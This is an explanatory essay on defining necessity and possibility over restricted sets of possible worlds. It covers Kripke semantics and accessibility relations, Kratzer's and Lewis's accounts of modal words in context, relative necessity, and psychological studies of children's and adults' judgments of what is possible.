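# Necessity and Possibility over a Restricted Set of Possible Worlds, and How Far the Set Should Reach

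## What does it mean to define necessity and possibility over a set of worlds?

A modal claim is about what must or could be so, rather than what merely is so. Examples are "seven is necessarily prime" and "it could have rained yesterday". Philosophers commonly analyse such claims using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. On this analysis, a statement is necessary when it holds in every world in a given set, and possible when it holds in at least one of them. Modal logic, the study of how modal claims follow from one another, took its present form around this idea in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Linguists and computer scientists have since used possible worlds too.

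Whether something is necessary or possible then depends on which worlds are in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with a list of everyday claims about what cannot happen. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. These reasons have little in common, yet "cannot" may well mean the same thing in each claim, namely that the thing happens in none of the worlds that count. The claims differ in which worlds count. Those worlds form the *admissible set*, which context usually determines without anyone stating it.

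### Worlds and propositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the actual world as the situation that includes all others. A person at a desk is part of a situation that takes in the room, which is part of a larger one that takes in the house, then the city, and so on, with the actual world as the limit of the series. A battle that was won might have been lost, or a species that survived might have died out, and each complete alternative to how things are as a whole is another possible world. An alternative is complete if it settles every question of fact. A novel describes only part of a world. *Moby-Dick*, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Modal Metaphysics*, leaves open whether anyone shot Lincoln.

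Philosophers disagree about what worlds are. David Lewis held that they are as concrete as our own, and many others take them to be abstract objects of some kind. The definitions below work either way. Perry, in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds*, points out that for the purposes of logic worlds "are just indices for models", that is, points at which each sentence is true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* lists stages of a process, information states and bare points in a graph among the things that logicians now use as worlds.

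A *proposition* is the content of a sentence, usually modeled as the set of worlds where the sentence is true. The proposition that it is raining is the set of worlds where it is raining. Logical operations then become operations on sets. "Not P" is the set of worlds outside P, "P and Q" is the set of worlds in both P and Q, and "P or Q" is the set of worlds in at least one of them. P entails Q when every world in P is also in Q.

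A known problem with this model is that sentences true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so if the truths of arithmetic hold in all worlds, they all express the same one. Perry points out that this is awkward for theories of knowledge, because "Elwood knows that 7 + 5 = 12" would then seem to imply that Elwood knows every other mathematical truth. The problem matters little for necessity and possibility, because their definitions depend only on the worlds in which a sentence is true.

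### The two definitions and what follows from them

Write A(w) for the admissible set at a world w. Then:

- P is *necessary* at w if P is true at every world in A(w), that is, if A(w) lies wholly inside P.
- P is *possible* at w if P is true at some world in A(w), that is, if A(w) and P overlap.

Logicians write □P for "necessarily P" and ◇P for "possibly P". A proposition is contingent when both it and its negation are possible.

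Definitions of necessity bring in other worlds because a sentence's truth value at the actual world doesn't determine whether it is necessarily true. Suppose, following an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on possible worlds, that John's only pets are two dogs. "All John's dogs are mammals" and "all John's pets are mammals" are then both true. If we add "necessarily" to the front of each, the first is still true but the second is false, because John could have kept a canary. A truth table for "necessarily" would have to give both the same result, since the original sentences have the same truth value.

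Necessity and possibility can each be defined in terms of the other. P is possible at w when some world in A(w) is a P-world, which is true exactly when not every world in A(w) is a not-P-world. So ◇P is equivalent to "not □ not P", and by the same reasoning □P is equivalent to "not ◇ not P". "All" and "some" are related in the same way, and necessity and possibility share other logical properties with them. If "P and Q" is necessary, then so is each part. But "P or Q" may be necessary when neither part is. For example, a coin may land heads or tails in every admissible world, but heads in some and tails in others.

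Suppose a set of worlds A lies inside a larger set B. Anything true in every world in B is true in every world in A, so whatever is necessary over B is necessary over A. Anything true in some world in A is true in some world in B, because B contains that world too, so whatever is possible over A is possible over B. Enlarging the set can therefore add possibilities and, by including a world where P is false, remove necessities, but it can't remove possibilities or add necessities. A proposition that is contingent over A is also contingent over B, because B still contains worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false, so a contingent truth can become necessary only if worlds are removed from the set.

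The terms "strict" and "lax" are easy to get backwards. *Counterfactuals* (2025), a teaching handout on David Lewis's account of conditionals, represents the admissible worlds as a sphere around the world of evaluation and calls a necessity *stricter* the larger its sphere. Whatever is necessary in a stricter sense is also necessary in a laxer one. A smaller sphere gives a laxer necessity because a proposition has to be true at fewer worlds to count as necessary.

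If A(w) contains only w itself, then whatever is true at w is necessary there and whatever is false is impossible. The handout calls this fatalistic necessity. If A(w) is empty, every proposition is necessary, even a contradiction, because there is no admissible world where it fails. Nothing is possible, because there is no admissible world where anything holds. The inference from "necessary" to "possible" therefore depends on the set having at least one member. Logicians who want to guarantee that inference adopt the principle □P → ◇P, known as D, which requires A(w) to be non-empty for every world w.

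### An example with ten worlds

This example has ten worlds, w0 to w9, and w0 is the actual world. Worlds w0, w1 and w2 closely resemble the actual world, w0 to w5 obey its laws of nature, and all ten are logically possible.

Let P be the proposition that every flight from London to New York takes an hour or more, and suppose that P is true at w0, w1, w2 and w4 and nowhere else. At w3 and w5, engineers working within the laws of nature have built much faster aircraft. Let Q be the proposition that some flight on that route outruns light, and suppose that Q is true only at w8. The verdicts at w0 are these:

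| Admissible set | P (true at w0, w1, w2, w4) | Q (true at w8) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar worlds, w0 to w2 | necessary, possible | not necessary, not possible |
| Lawful worlds, w0 to w5 | not necessary, possible | not necessary, not possible |
| All ten worlds | not necessary, possible | not necessary, possible |

The sentence "Nobody can make the crossing in under an hour" is true if we consider only the similar worlds, but false if we consider all the lawful ones. The facts about w0 are the same in both cases, so two people could agree on every fact about aircraft and still argue over the sentence.

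A single world can make a proposition possible or keep it from being necessary. Over the lawful worlds, w3 is enough to keep P from being necessary, so w5 makes no difference. Over all ten worlds, Q is possible only because of w8. The definitions contain no probabilities or degrees, so an outlandish world in the set counts as much as the most ordinary one.

The size of the set determines how many propositions are necessary or impossible. With ten worlds in total, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 propositions, one for each subset of the worlds. A proposition that is necessary over a set of n worlds must include all n, but may include or leave out each of the other 10 − n, so there are 2¹⁰⁻ⁿ necessary propositions. There are equally many impossible ones, since an impossible proposition must leave out all n worlds but may include any of the others.

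| Admissible set | Necessary | Impossible | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| w0 only | 512 | 512 | 0 |
| w0 to w2 | 128 | 128 | 768 |
| w0 to w5 | 16 | 16 | 992 |
| All ten | 1 | 1 | 1,022 |

If the set contains every world, the only necessary proposition is the one true in all of them. Every proposition is both necessary and impossible if the set is empty.

This example assumes, for simplicity, that every similar world is lawful and every lawful world is logically possible, so each set is contained in the next. But a world could match the actual world in almost every detail and still break one of the actual world's laws. If the set of similar worlds included such a world, neither that set nor the set of lawful worlds would contain the other, and the argument about enlargement would no longer apply to them.

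### When the set varies from world to world

The claims so far were all evaluated at w0, so one admissible set at a time was enough. To evaluate "it is possible that P is necessary" at w0, one must check whether P is necessary at any world in A(w0), so each of those worlds needs an admissible set of its own. The rule that assigns a set to each world is the *accessibility relation*, where v is accessible from w when v belongs to A(w). Kripke (1963), in *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I*, reads this as "v is possible relative to w", meaning that every proposition true at v is possible at w.

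Perry gives an example of why the sets might differ. Let A(w) contain the worlds that obey w's laws of physics. Suppose w5 has all the laws of the actual world, w0, and one extra, that no golf ball travels more than 200 yards. Since w5 breaks no law of w0, it is accessible from w0. But golf balls at w0 regularly fly farther than that, so w0 breaks a law of w5 and is not accessible from it. At w0, then, it is possible that it is necessary that no golf ball travels more than 200 yards, even though some there do.

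How such nested claims behave depends on the properties of the accessibility relation. Some principles hold whatever those properties are. For instance, if P and "P implies Q" are both necessary at w, then Q is necessary at w, because Q is true at every world where P and "P implies Q" are both true. The logic that puts no conditions on accessibility is called K, after Kripke. Further principles correspond to conditions on the relation.

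The principle T is □P → P, meaning that whatever is necessary is true. It holds when every world is accessible from itself, because w is then in A(w), and whatever is true throughout A(w) is true at w. T is hard to deny for physical necessity, but it fails for obligation. If the admissible worlds are those where people do what they ought, nobody commits murder in any of them. People do commit murder in the actual world, so the actual world is not in its own admissible set.

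B is the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible (P → □◇P). Suppose P is true at w, and take any v accessible from w. If accessibility is symmetric, w is also accessible from v, so P is possible at v. Perry's golf balls are a counterexample when accessibility isn't symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* explains why B can seem obvious even without this condition. The English sentence "if P, then necessarily P is possible" can also mean that the whole conditional is necessary, □(P → ◇P), which already follows from T. An equivalent form of B is ◇□P → P, the principle that whatever is possibly necessary is true, which few people find obvious.

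4 is the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary (□P → □□P). It holds if accessibility is transitive, because every world accessible from a world v in A(w) is then also accessible from w, so whatever is true throughout A(w) is true throughout A(v). Kripke states the principle in terms of possibility, as "what is possibly possible is possible". If admissible worlds are those that closely resemble the starting world, 4 is doubtful, because small differences can add up to a large one over successive steps.

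The match runs in the other direction too. When accessibility lacks one of these properties, there is always some proposition that violates the corresponding principle:

| Principle | Property of accessibility | Where the property fails | Proposition that breaks the principle at w |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: □P → P | reflexive | w is not in A(w) | the set A(w) itself |
| B: P → □◇P | symmetric | v is in A(w), but w is not in A(v) | the set containing only w |
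| 4: □P → □□P | transitive | v is in A(w) and u in A(v), but u is not in A(w) | the set A(w) itself |

Adding 4 to T gives the system S4, and adding both 4 and B gives S5, the strongest of the familiar systems. S5 also results from the simplest arrangement, in which every world has the same admissible set, and that set contains every world at which anyone evaluates a claim. Every world is then accessible from every world, including itself, so T, B and 4 all hold. Because the admissible set never varies, □P is true at all the worlds or at none, and the same goes for ◇P. Putting more boxes or diamonds in front of either therefore makes no difference to its truth. For example, "possibly necessarily P" is equivalent to "necessarily P".

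Without the proviso that the set contains every world of evaluation, T and B can fail. Suppose the admissible set is always the lawful worlds w0 to w5, and we evaluate at w8, which lies outside it. That no flight outruns light is true at all six lawful worlds, so it is necessary at w8, but it is false there, so T fails. B also fails, because Q is true at w8 but possible at no world. Principle 4 still holds, because the set is the same for every world of evaluation.

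S5 requires only that accessibility be reflexive, symmetric and transitive, not that all worlds share a single set. Such a relation divides the worlds into separate groups, each of which is the fixed set for its own members. Kripke explains why the same formulas are valid either way. Worlds that no chain of accessibility reaches from the starting world do not affect what is true there, so they can be deleted, which leaves a single group.

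The exact wording of a restriction therefore matters. The handout on Lewis defines physical necessity over the worlds whose physical laws are *the same as* those of w. Having the same laws is a reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation, so physical necessity in this sense obeys S5. Perry defines physical necessity over the worlds that *obey* the laws of w, whatever further laws they may have, and in this sense B fails.

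### From Leibniz to Kripke

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz never explicitly defined necessary truth as truth in all possible worlds, although he had all the tools to do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his modal metaphysics. That makes it shaky to credit him with the idea, as Perry and many others do. Leibniz did believe in infinitely many possible worlds, from which God chose the best to create, but the entry takes his account of necessity to rest on the analysis of concepts. On this account, a necessary truth is one whose analysis ends in an identity, as "2 + 2 = 4" reduces to "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1". The analysis of a contingent truth never ends, much like the search for a common measure of the side and diagonal of a square.

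Adams (1977), in *Leibniz's Theories of Contingency*, goes further and calls the familiar Leibniz, grandfather of possible-worlds semantics, "in large part a creature of misunderstanding". Still, possible worlds are part of what Adams considers Leibniz's main solution to the problem of contingency. In a letter of 1671, Leibniz had conceded that everything that happens is necessary, because God must choose the best. He later replied that other worlds remain possible "in their own natures", free of internal contradiction, even if God's goodness rules out choosing them. If the set includes only worlds compatible with God's will, it contains only the actual world, and fatalism follows. Leibniz avoided this by admitting every world that is consistent in itself.

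The logician Rudolf Carnap gave the explicit definition in a 1946 paper and in the book *Meaning and Necessity* a year later. He represented a world by a *state-description*, a list that contains, for each simple sentence of a language, either that sentence or its negation. *Kanger’s Early Semantics for Modal Logic* quotes him as writing that these lists "represent Leibniz’s possible worlds or Wittgenstein’s possible states of affairs". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, a sentence is necessary for Carnap when it holds in every state-description. He also gave each sentence a *range*, the class of state-descriptions where it holds, which is already close to the idea of a proposition as a set of worlds.

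Carnap always used the complete set of state-descriptions. Any simple sentence p holds in some of them, so "possibly p" came out as a truth of logic. But a truth of logic should remain true whatever sentence replaces p, and "possibly, p and not p" is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic* explains how Saul Kripke solved this problem in a 1959 paper. Kripke allowed any set of worlds, however small, and counted a formula as valid only if it is true whichever set one picks. One permitted set contains a single world where p is false, which makes "possibly p" false there and so no longer a truth of logic. The formal theory therefore included restricted sets of worlds before anyone had to decide which restriction suits which use of "must".

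Kripke's 1963 paper made two more changes. It treated worlds as points and used a separate function to assign truth values to sentences at each one, so two worlds can agree on every simple sentence and still differ in what is possible relative to them. It also added the accessibility relation, R. A model structure in the paper consists of a set K of worlds, one member G that represents the real world, and R, which is a reflexive relation on K. Kripke covered T, S4, S5 and the system based on B within one framework by varying the conditions on R.

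Stig Kanger, Richard Montague, Jaakko Hintikka and Arthur Prior had also been thinking about a relation between worlds, and Prior credited the idea to Peter Geach. Kripke reported discovering, when his paper was almost finished, that Bjarni Jónsson and Alfred Tarski had anticipated his theory in algebraic form. *The Genesis of Possible Worlds Semantics* follows the development through the work of twenty people, starting with Wittgenstein.

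Divers (2016), in *Philosophical Issues from Kripke's 'Semantical Considerations on Modal Logic'*, insists on separating this mathematics from its applications. The theory itself concerns sets and relations of any kind, so its results hold whether the members of K are worlds, moments of time or cities. It has no bearing on which worlds there are, or which of them belong in the set when somebody uses the word "must".

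## What fixes the set when someone says "can" or "must"?

"You must be home by now" is about what the evidence shows, while "you must be home by ten" is about a rule. The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued in the 1970s that "must" has the same meaning in both, rather than being ambiguous as "bank" is, and that the rest of the sentence or the conversation supplies the restriction.

### One meaning and a phrase to complete it

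*What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (Kratzer 1977) bases its argument on phrases such as "in view of". A course handout by Menéndez-Benito (2007) sets out the argument with three examples. It expands "John must have been the murderer" to "In view of the available evidence, John must have been the murderer". In the same way, John must go to jail in view of what the law provides, and he must sneeze in view of the present state of his nose.

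If "must" in the jail sentence already meant "must according to the law", the longer version would sound redundant because it would mention the law twice. It doesn't sound redundant, so "must" in the longer version is neutral between the law, the evidence and the state of someone's nose. A neutral "must" with an unspoken phrase also gives the short version the right meaning, so we don't need a special legal "must".

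The number of possible restrictions is also evidence against the view that modal words are ambiguous. Almost anything can follow "in view of", including a budget, the rules of chess or what an aunt would like for her birthday, and an ambiguity theory would need a separate meaning for each. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, agrees that the supposed meanings are "altogether too numerous" and treats modal verbs as "unambiguous but relative". Still, not every modal word can take every restriction, since some languages reserve certain words for evidence and others for rules.

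Kratzer first defined "must" and "can" in terms of the propositions picked out by a phrase such as "in view of what the law provides". What must be so is whatever logically follows from those propositions, and what can be so is whatever is compatible with them. The admissible set therefore contains the worlds where all of those propositions are true. Because what the law provides differs from world to world, the phrase determines an accessibility relation rather than a single set of worlds.

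The definition gives the wrong result when the propositions conflict. Suppose one court rules that owners are liable when their dogs damage a hedge, and another court rules that they aren't. No world makes both rulings true, so the admissible set is empty. The definition then implies that, in view of what the courts have ruled, everyone must commit murder. Kratzer spent the second half of the 1977 paper on this problem.

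### Facts held fixed and a standard for ranking

Kratzer split the restriction into two parts in a 1981 article, which she later condensed for a handbook as *Modality* (Kratzer 1991). The *modal base* is a body of facts held fixed, and the *ordering source* is a standard that ranks the worlds compatible with those facts. "Must" then requires truth in all the top-ranked worlds.

An example in von Fintel (2006), *Modality and Language*, shows why both ingredients are needed. Robin has double-parked, and someone says "Robin must pay a fine". Suppose the traffic bylaws forbid double-parking and demand a fine from anyone who does it, and consider three worlds:

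| World | Robin double-parks | Robin pays a fine | Bylaws broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | no | none |
| b | yes | yes | the ban on double-parking |
| c | yes | no | the ban and the demand for a fine |

If the admissible set contained only worlds where everyone obeys the bylaws, it would contain just world a, where Robin pays nothing, and the sentence would be false. Holding fixed that Robin double-parked removes world a. The bylaws then rank b above c, and Robin pays in b, so the sentence is true. As von Fintel points out, the sentence could be false either because Robin didn't double-park or because the bylaws don't require a fine.

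Ranking also helps with the conflicting court rulings. No world satisfies both rulings about hedges, but some worlds satisfy one of them along with every other ruling, and these rank highest. Nobody commits murder in any of these worlds, but the dog owners are liable in some and not in others, so the law leaves their liability open.

When a claim is about evidence, the set includes only worlds consistent with what someone knows, and these may be ranked by how normal they are. Someone who says "She must be home by now" sets aside worlds where her train has broken down, unless there is some sign that it has.

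A speaker can settle which facts count without knowing what they are. In *Decomposing modal thought*, Phillips and Kratzer describe a friend who points to a cardboard box and says "You can ship the pot in this box". The pot is cast iron, and the bottom of the box has rotted, though neither person knows it. The friend's claim is false because the box's actual condition, including the rot, is among the facts held fixed.

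Other claims hold fixed only what the speaker knows. Someone sees Raphael in the distance and thinks that he might be Matt. If the facts held fixed included the man himself, he would be Raphael in every admissible world and the thought would be false. But the thought seems true, and Phillips and Kratzer explain this by holding fixed the observer's memories and perceptions, which fit either man.

### The same person can and cannot

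Holding more facts fixed leaves fewer worlds, so it may turn a true "can" into a false one. In "The Paradoxes of Time Travel" (1976), Lewis compares himself with an ape. The ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system make that impossible. Lewis can, if we hold fixed only the corresponding facts about his own body. If we also hold fixed the fact that he never learned Finnish, he can't speak it.

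Lewis used this point to explain the case of Tim, a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather in 1921. Tim has a rifle, good aim and a clear view, and relative to those facts he can do it. Relative to a larger body of facts that includes the grandfather's survival, he can't. The two claims don't contradict each other because they concern different sets of worlds.

If we hold every fact fixed, including facts about the future, we get fatalistic necessity, and nobody can do anything except what they will do. Lewis accuses fatalists of taking facts that ordinary uses of "can" leave out and disguising them as facts of a kind we do count.

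### How a remark moves the boundary

The admissible set can change in the middle of a conversation because the context can change. Lewis compares this with the score in a baseball game. The score determines which moves are correct, and so does the score of a conversation, which includes what the speakers presuppose and which possibilities they are ignoring. A batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't change the count to four. In a conversation, though, if a remark would be true only under a different score, the score tends to change to make it true, provided that nobody objects. Lewis calls this *accommodation*.

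In Lewis's example, an elected official facing an embarrassment says that he must either destroy the evidence or claim that he did it to stop Communism. Up to this point, he and Lewis have both been ignoring possibilities that would end his career. Lewis replies that the official could put the public interest first for once. This reply would be false if the set stayed the same, so the set expands to include worlds where the official ruins his career. Those worlds then stay in the set, so if he protests "I can't do that", he is mistaken.

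A sceptic can make the same move. Suppose someone sees a cat in a carton and says "I just can't be wrong about that". The sceptic replies that a demon might be deceiving him. This reply adds worlds with deceiving demons to the set, so the person has to concede that he could be wrong. Lewis holds that the person's original claim was still true when he made it.

According to Lewis, the boundary moves outward easily but is hard to move back, and he says he doesn't know why. A likely reason is that people can't ignore a possibility on request, because the request itself mentions it, as "forget about the demon" does. In 1996, Lewis adopted the related rule that if someone is attending to a possibility, they aren't ignoring it.

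Some ways of narrowing the set are exceptions to the asymmetry. Saying "The bridge is closed, so you can't get there by eight" removes worlds, and hearers readily accept it because it gives them a fact. A person with authority can also narrow the set, as in another of Lewis's examples, where a master forbids something to a slave and the range of permissible actions shrinks at once.

### Does the wider set have a better claim to truth?

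Lewis sees no reason to think that the sceptic and the critic have uncovered what was true all along. It can seem that they have, because the change they make is hard to reverse, but that doesn't make it an advance toward truth.

One way to test his view is to put the restriction into words. "If I am to stay in office, I must either destroy the evidence or say I was fighting Communism" is just as true after the critic's remark as before it. The critic has only brought up worlds that the sentence wasn't about, which doesn't refute it. The official still deliberated badly, because he left out an option he ought to have considered, but that doesn't make his sentence false.

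The opposite view, that a wider set always gives a truer verdict, also has no clear stopping point. On that view, it would be false that you can't leave a palace whose doors are locked, because the doors are open in some world with our laws of nature. But someone who asks whether they can leave wants to know about the doors as they are. Widening the set further would add worlds with other laws, and then it would be true that things can travel faster than light.

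Lewis's view explains the cat example less well. "Unless something is deceiving me, I can't be wrong about the cat" is true but much weaker than what the man seemed to claim. He presumably thought that his evidence ruled out the demon. On Lewis's account, the demon was outside the set only because nobody had mentioned it, and a sceptic could fairly reply that the man's evidence never ruled it out.

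Lewis would answer that everyday claims to certainty never meant more than that, and he compares them to claims about flatness. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that hardly anything is flat, since he can find something flatter than almost anything you call flat. Lewis replies that Unger has raised the standard of precision, and that the pavement was flat by the earlier standard. "It is no fault in a context that we can move out of it", he writes. The reply is convincing for pavements, but it is less clear that it works for "I can't be wrong", because someone who says this seems to be promising that no such move would make a difference.

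The wider set does have a better claim when it contains the actual world and the narrower set doesn't. Suppose the thing in the carton is a stuffed toy. Nobody has mentioned toys, but the man who says he can't be wrong is wrong. The admissible set has to contain the actual world to guarantee that whatever is necessary is true, so widening a set to include it corrects a mistake. Lewis's 1996 account includes this requirement as a rule that no one may properly ignore the possibility that actually obtains. His 1979 claim is safest when both sets contain the actual world.

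### Does every restriction yield a kind of necessity?

If any body of facts can restrict the set, there seem to be as many kinds of necessity as there are bodies of facts. The philosophers Bob Hale and Jessica Leech examine what they call the standard account of *relative necessity*, which Timothy Smiley stated in a classic form. Let C be some proposition, such as the conjunction of the laws of physics. Then p is necessary relative to C when it is logically necessary that if C then p (□(C → p)), and possible relative to C when C and p are logically compatible (◇(C ∧ p)). The admissible worlds are those where C is true.

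Every proposition follows from itself, so every proposition is necessary relative to something. If C describes the contents of someone's desk drawer, it may be "drawer-necessary" that all the pencils in the drawer are blunt. Defenders of the account can reply that the laws of physics are an interesting choice of C, while most others are not. But the laws also follow from themselves, so the account makes them necessary for the same trivial reason. Kit Fine, among others, thinks natural necessity must amount to more than this.

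The account also gives wrong results for nested claims. Whether p follows from C is a matter of logic, so if it follows, it follows at every world, assuming that logical necessity obeys principle 4. So if it is drawer-necessary that the pencils are blunt, it is physically necessary that this is drawer-necessary. But the laws of physics don't determine what anyone keeps in a drawer. Lloyd Humberstone, who raised the problem, traced it to a loss of information. The proposition C picks out the same set of worlds at every world, whereas an accessibility relation can give each world its own set.

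Hale and Leech also object that a person has to be able to state C to use the account. But people who couldn't state a single law of physics understand the question of whether a human being could run at 200 miles an hour.

Their reformulation replaces C with a description of a kind of proposition, Φ, such as "is a law of physics":

□_Φ p means that there are propositions q₁, …, qₙ, all of kind Φ, such that □((q₁ ∧ … ∧ qₙ) → p).

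So p is physically necessary when some laws of physics, whatever they are, together entail it. The definition allows several laws because p may follow from two together but from neither alone. It also handles nested claims better, since the laws may differ between worlds. Suppose it is a law that no signal travels faster than light, and consider a world where this is true only by accident. That world obeys our law, so it is physically possible relative to ours. But at that world it isn't physically necessary that no signal travels faster than light, so principle 4 fails.

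If a world has at least one law and only finitely many, this definition gives the same results as an admissible set containing every world that obeys those laws. The results differ at a world with no laws. With no propositions of kind Φ to entail anything, nothing is physically necessary there, not even that if it rains, it rains. If "possible" means "not necessarily not", even a contradiction is physically possible there. No set of worlds gives that result, because a contradiction isn't true at any world.

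The logician David Makinson regards it as a defect that logical truths can fail to be physically necessary. Hale and Leech accept this, and say it looks odd only to someone who thinks claims of relative necessity are fundamentally about worlds. Readers who disagree with them could let n be zero, so that p also counts as necessary when it follows from no premises. Logical truths would then count as necessary again.

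Necessity is just as easy to obtain under the reformulation, because Φ could still be "describes the drawer". Formally, every restriction yields a kind of necessity, and the choice of Φ makes some kinds worth having.

Hale and Leech also warn that their definition may not suit knowledge, morality or law. If Φ is "is known", every logical truth becomes necessary as soon as anyone knows anything, so nobody could truly say that an unproved theorem might be false. If two statutes contradict each other, everything becomes legally required. Kratzer's ranking of worlds solves the problem with the statutes but not the one with the theorem, because the theorem is true in every world, however the worlds are ranked.

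### Which possibilities people leave out by default

Psychologists have studied which possibilities people count when no phrase specifies the set. In 2007, Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged four to eight whether certain events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary (eating an apple), some were improbable (keeping a lion as a pet), and some were impossible (walking through a wall). The children accepted the ordinary events and rejected the impossible ones, as adults do. But the four-year-olds rejected the improbable events nearly as often as the impossible ones. Six-year-olds rejected the improbable events about half the time, and even eight-year-olds accepted them less often than adults did.

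*Denying the possible*, a review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), reports that many studies have since found the same pattern, including some in China and Iran. Low probability alone doesn't produce it, since children shown a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one generally agree that someone who draws without looking could get the red one. But they often deny that people can break rules, for instance by lying to a parent.

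Kratzer's account suggests an innocent explanation. "Could" can also concern what is permissible, so perhaps the children meant that nobody should keep a lion. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, tested this with 159 children aged four to seven. They asked one group whether someone could do each of twelve things. They asked the other whether anyone had ever done them, which can't be a question about permission. Four of the things were ordinary, four improbable (such as having a pet peacock) and four immoral (such as ripping up someone else's drawing on purpose).

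The two groups gave similar answers. For improbable events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of "yes" answers was 29 to 42 percent when children were asked whether the events could happen, and 15 to 28 percent when asked whether they ever had. For immoral events, children under five mostly said no to both questions, and children older than about six years and four months mostly said yes. In a second experiment, 61 children aged five to seven judged whether somebody's claim to have done one of these things could be true. They mostly rejected the improbable claims and split about evenly on the immoral ones.

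The answers about peacocks are weak evidence by themselves, because a child who has never heard of a pet peacock might reasonably guess that nobody has had one, while thinking that somebody could. The answers about immoral acts are harder to explain this way, because young children see other children cheat and break things, and do it themselves. When they deny that anyone has ever done such things, they leave the actual world out of the set. But each child answered only one kind of question, so the experiments can't show that the same children who deny that something could happen also deny that it ever has.

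Adults show traces of the same tendency when they have to hurry. In an experiment from *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017; described in the Harvard Gazette, 2017), online participants read about people with a problem to solve and judged whether various solutions were possible. Some solutions were immoral, such as mugging someone, and others were physically impossible, such as turning a hat into a candy bar. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least that long. Those who waited called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible, and those who hurried did so more often.

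Goulding and colleagues note that time pressure doesn't make people more likely to call ordinary or improbable events impossible, so haste doesn't simply make people say "impossible". FORRT, which tracks replications, lists one attempt to repeat the finding, by Watkins and Brandt in 2019, and it succeeded.

The quarter among people who had time to think is puzzling, since anyone who reflects knows that muggings happen. Pabla and colleagues suspect that some adults took the question to be about permission. On Kratzer's account, reading the question that way is nearly the same as leaving immoral worlds out of the set, so it is hard to tell from the experiment whether people misunderstood the question or took a narrow view of what could happen. Phillips's own summary in TheScienceBreaker, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, suggests why a narrow default might be useful.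 Someone looking for a solution can't consider every possible action, and immoral ones are seldom good solutions, so leaving them out at first saves effort.

Phillips and Kratzer approach the default differently, by asking which facts children hold fixed. They reinterpret a 2006 study by Elizabeth Robinson and colleagues, in which children aged four to six had to catch a building block as it came through a door of the same colour. In one version, the experimenter was about to draw a block from a bag of orange and green ones, and four- and five-year-olds put trays under both the orange and green doors. In the other version, the experimenter had already drawn the block and hidden it behind its door. The children still didn't know its colour, but they put out only one tray.

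According to Phillips and Kratzer, the children held fixed the situation in front of them. Before the draw, that situation leaves the colour open. Afterwards, it includes a block of a definite colour behind a definite door, so the block is in the same place in every admissible world, and the children guess because they don't know where that is. To see that both doors are still possible, they would have to hold their own knowledge fixed instead, like the observer who thinks that Raphael might be Matt.

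Brian Leahy and Carey had concluded from similar failures that young children can't represent several incompatible possibilities at once. Children who put out two trays before the draw seem able to do so. Phillips and Kratzer fitted their explanation to known results, but it also predicts that children will start putting out both trays after the draw at about the age when they learn to reason about their own ignorance, which Phillips and Kratzer place at around six.

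## Should the set contain every logically possible world?

Children who deny that anyone could own a peacock leave out worlds they should count. Nobody could make that mistake if the set always contained every logically possible world. But philosophers use "logically possible" in three senses, and the same description of a world can be possible in one sense but not in another.

### Form, meaning and essence

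A sentence is *narrowly* logically possible if it is consistent in a stated formal logic. The logic fixes the meanings of a few words, such as "not", "and", "all" and "some", and treats the rest as blanks. "Some bachelor is not a bachelor" has the form "some F is not F", which is inconsistent whatever F stands for. "Some bachelor is married" has the form "some F is G", which is consistent, so it is narrowly possible.

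A statement is *broadly* logically possible if it is consistent given the meanings of all its words. "Bachelor" means "unmarried man", so a married bachelor is not broadly possible.

A description is *metaphysically* possible if things could have been that way, given what they essentially are. Kripke's best-known examples show how this differs from the other two kinds of possibility. The description "some gold has atomic number 78" (that is, 78 protons in each atom) is consistent in form. The meanings of its words don't rule it out either, because people used "gold" competently for thousands of years before anyone had heard of protons. (If a chemist now defines gold as element 79, the description conflicts with that definition, so the example relies on the older use.) Yet Kripke argued that gold could not have had atomic number 78.

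His argument starts from the word "gold", which picks out the same substance in every world and so is what Kripke calls a *rigid designator*. The phrase "the most annoying person in history" isn't one, because it may pick out Fred in this world and Cleopatra in another. So the question of whether gold could have had 78 protons is about the substance we call gold in this world. If its atomic number is part of what it is, then a metal with 78 protons in another world isn't gold, even if it is yellow and heavy. Reflection supports the conditional "if gold has atomic number 79, then it has that number necessarily", and we know from chemistry that it does have that number. It follows that gold necessarily has atomic number 79, a truth that people could learn only from experience.

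The doubtful premise is that atomic number is essential to gold. Someone who thinks that colour, weight and use make something gold will reject it and say that the other world does contain gold.

| Description | Narrowly possible | Broadly possible | Metaphysically possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some bachelor is not a bachelor | no | no | no |
| Some bachelor is married | yes | no | no |
| Some gold has atomic number 78 | yes | yes | no |
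| Julius exists but did not invent the zip | yes | no | yes |

The last row, which adapts an example by Gareth Evans, shows that metaphysical possibility isn't always the strictest of the three. Suppose we introduce "Julius" as a rigid name for whoever in fact invented the zip. Anyone who knows how we introduced the name can rule out, without further evidence, that Julius exists and didn't invent the zip. But this is metaphysically possible, because he could have gone into sales instead.

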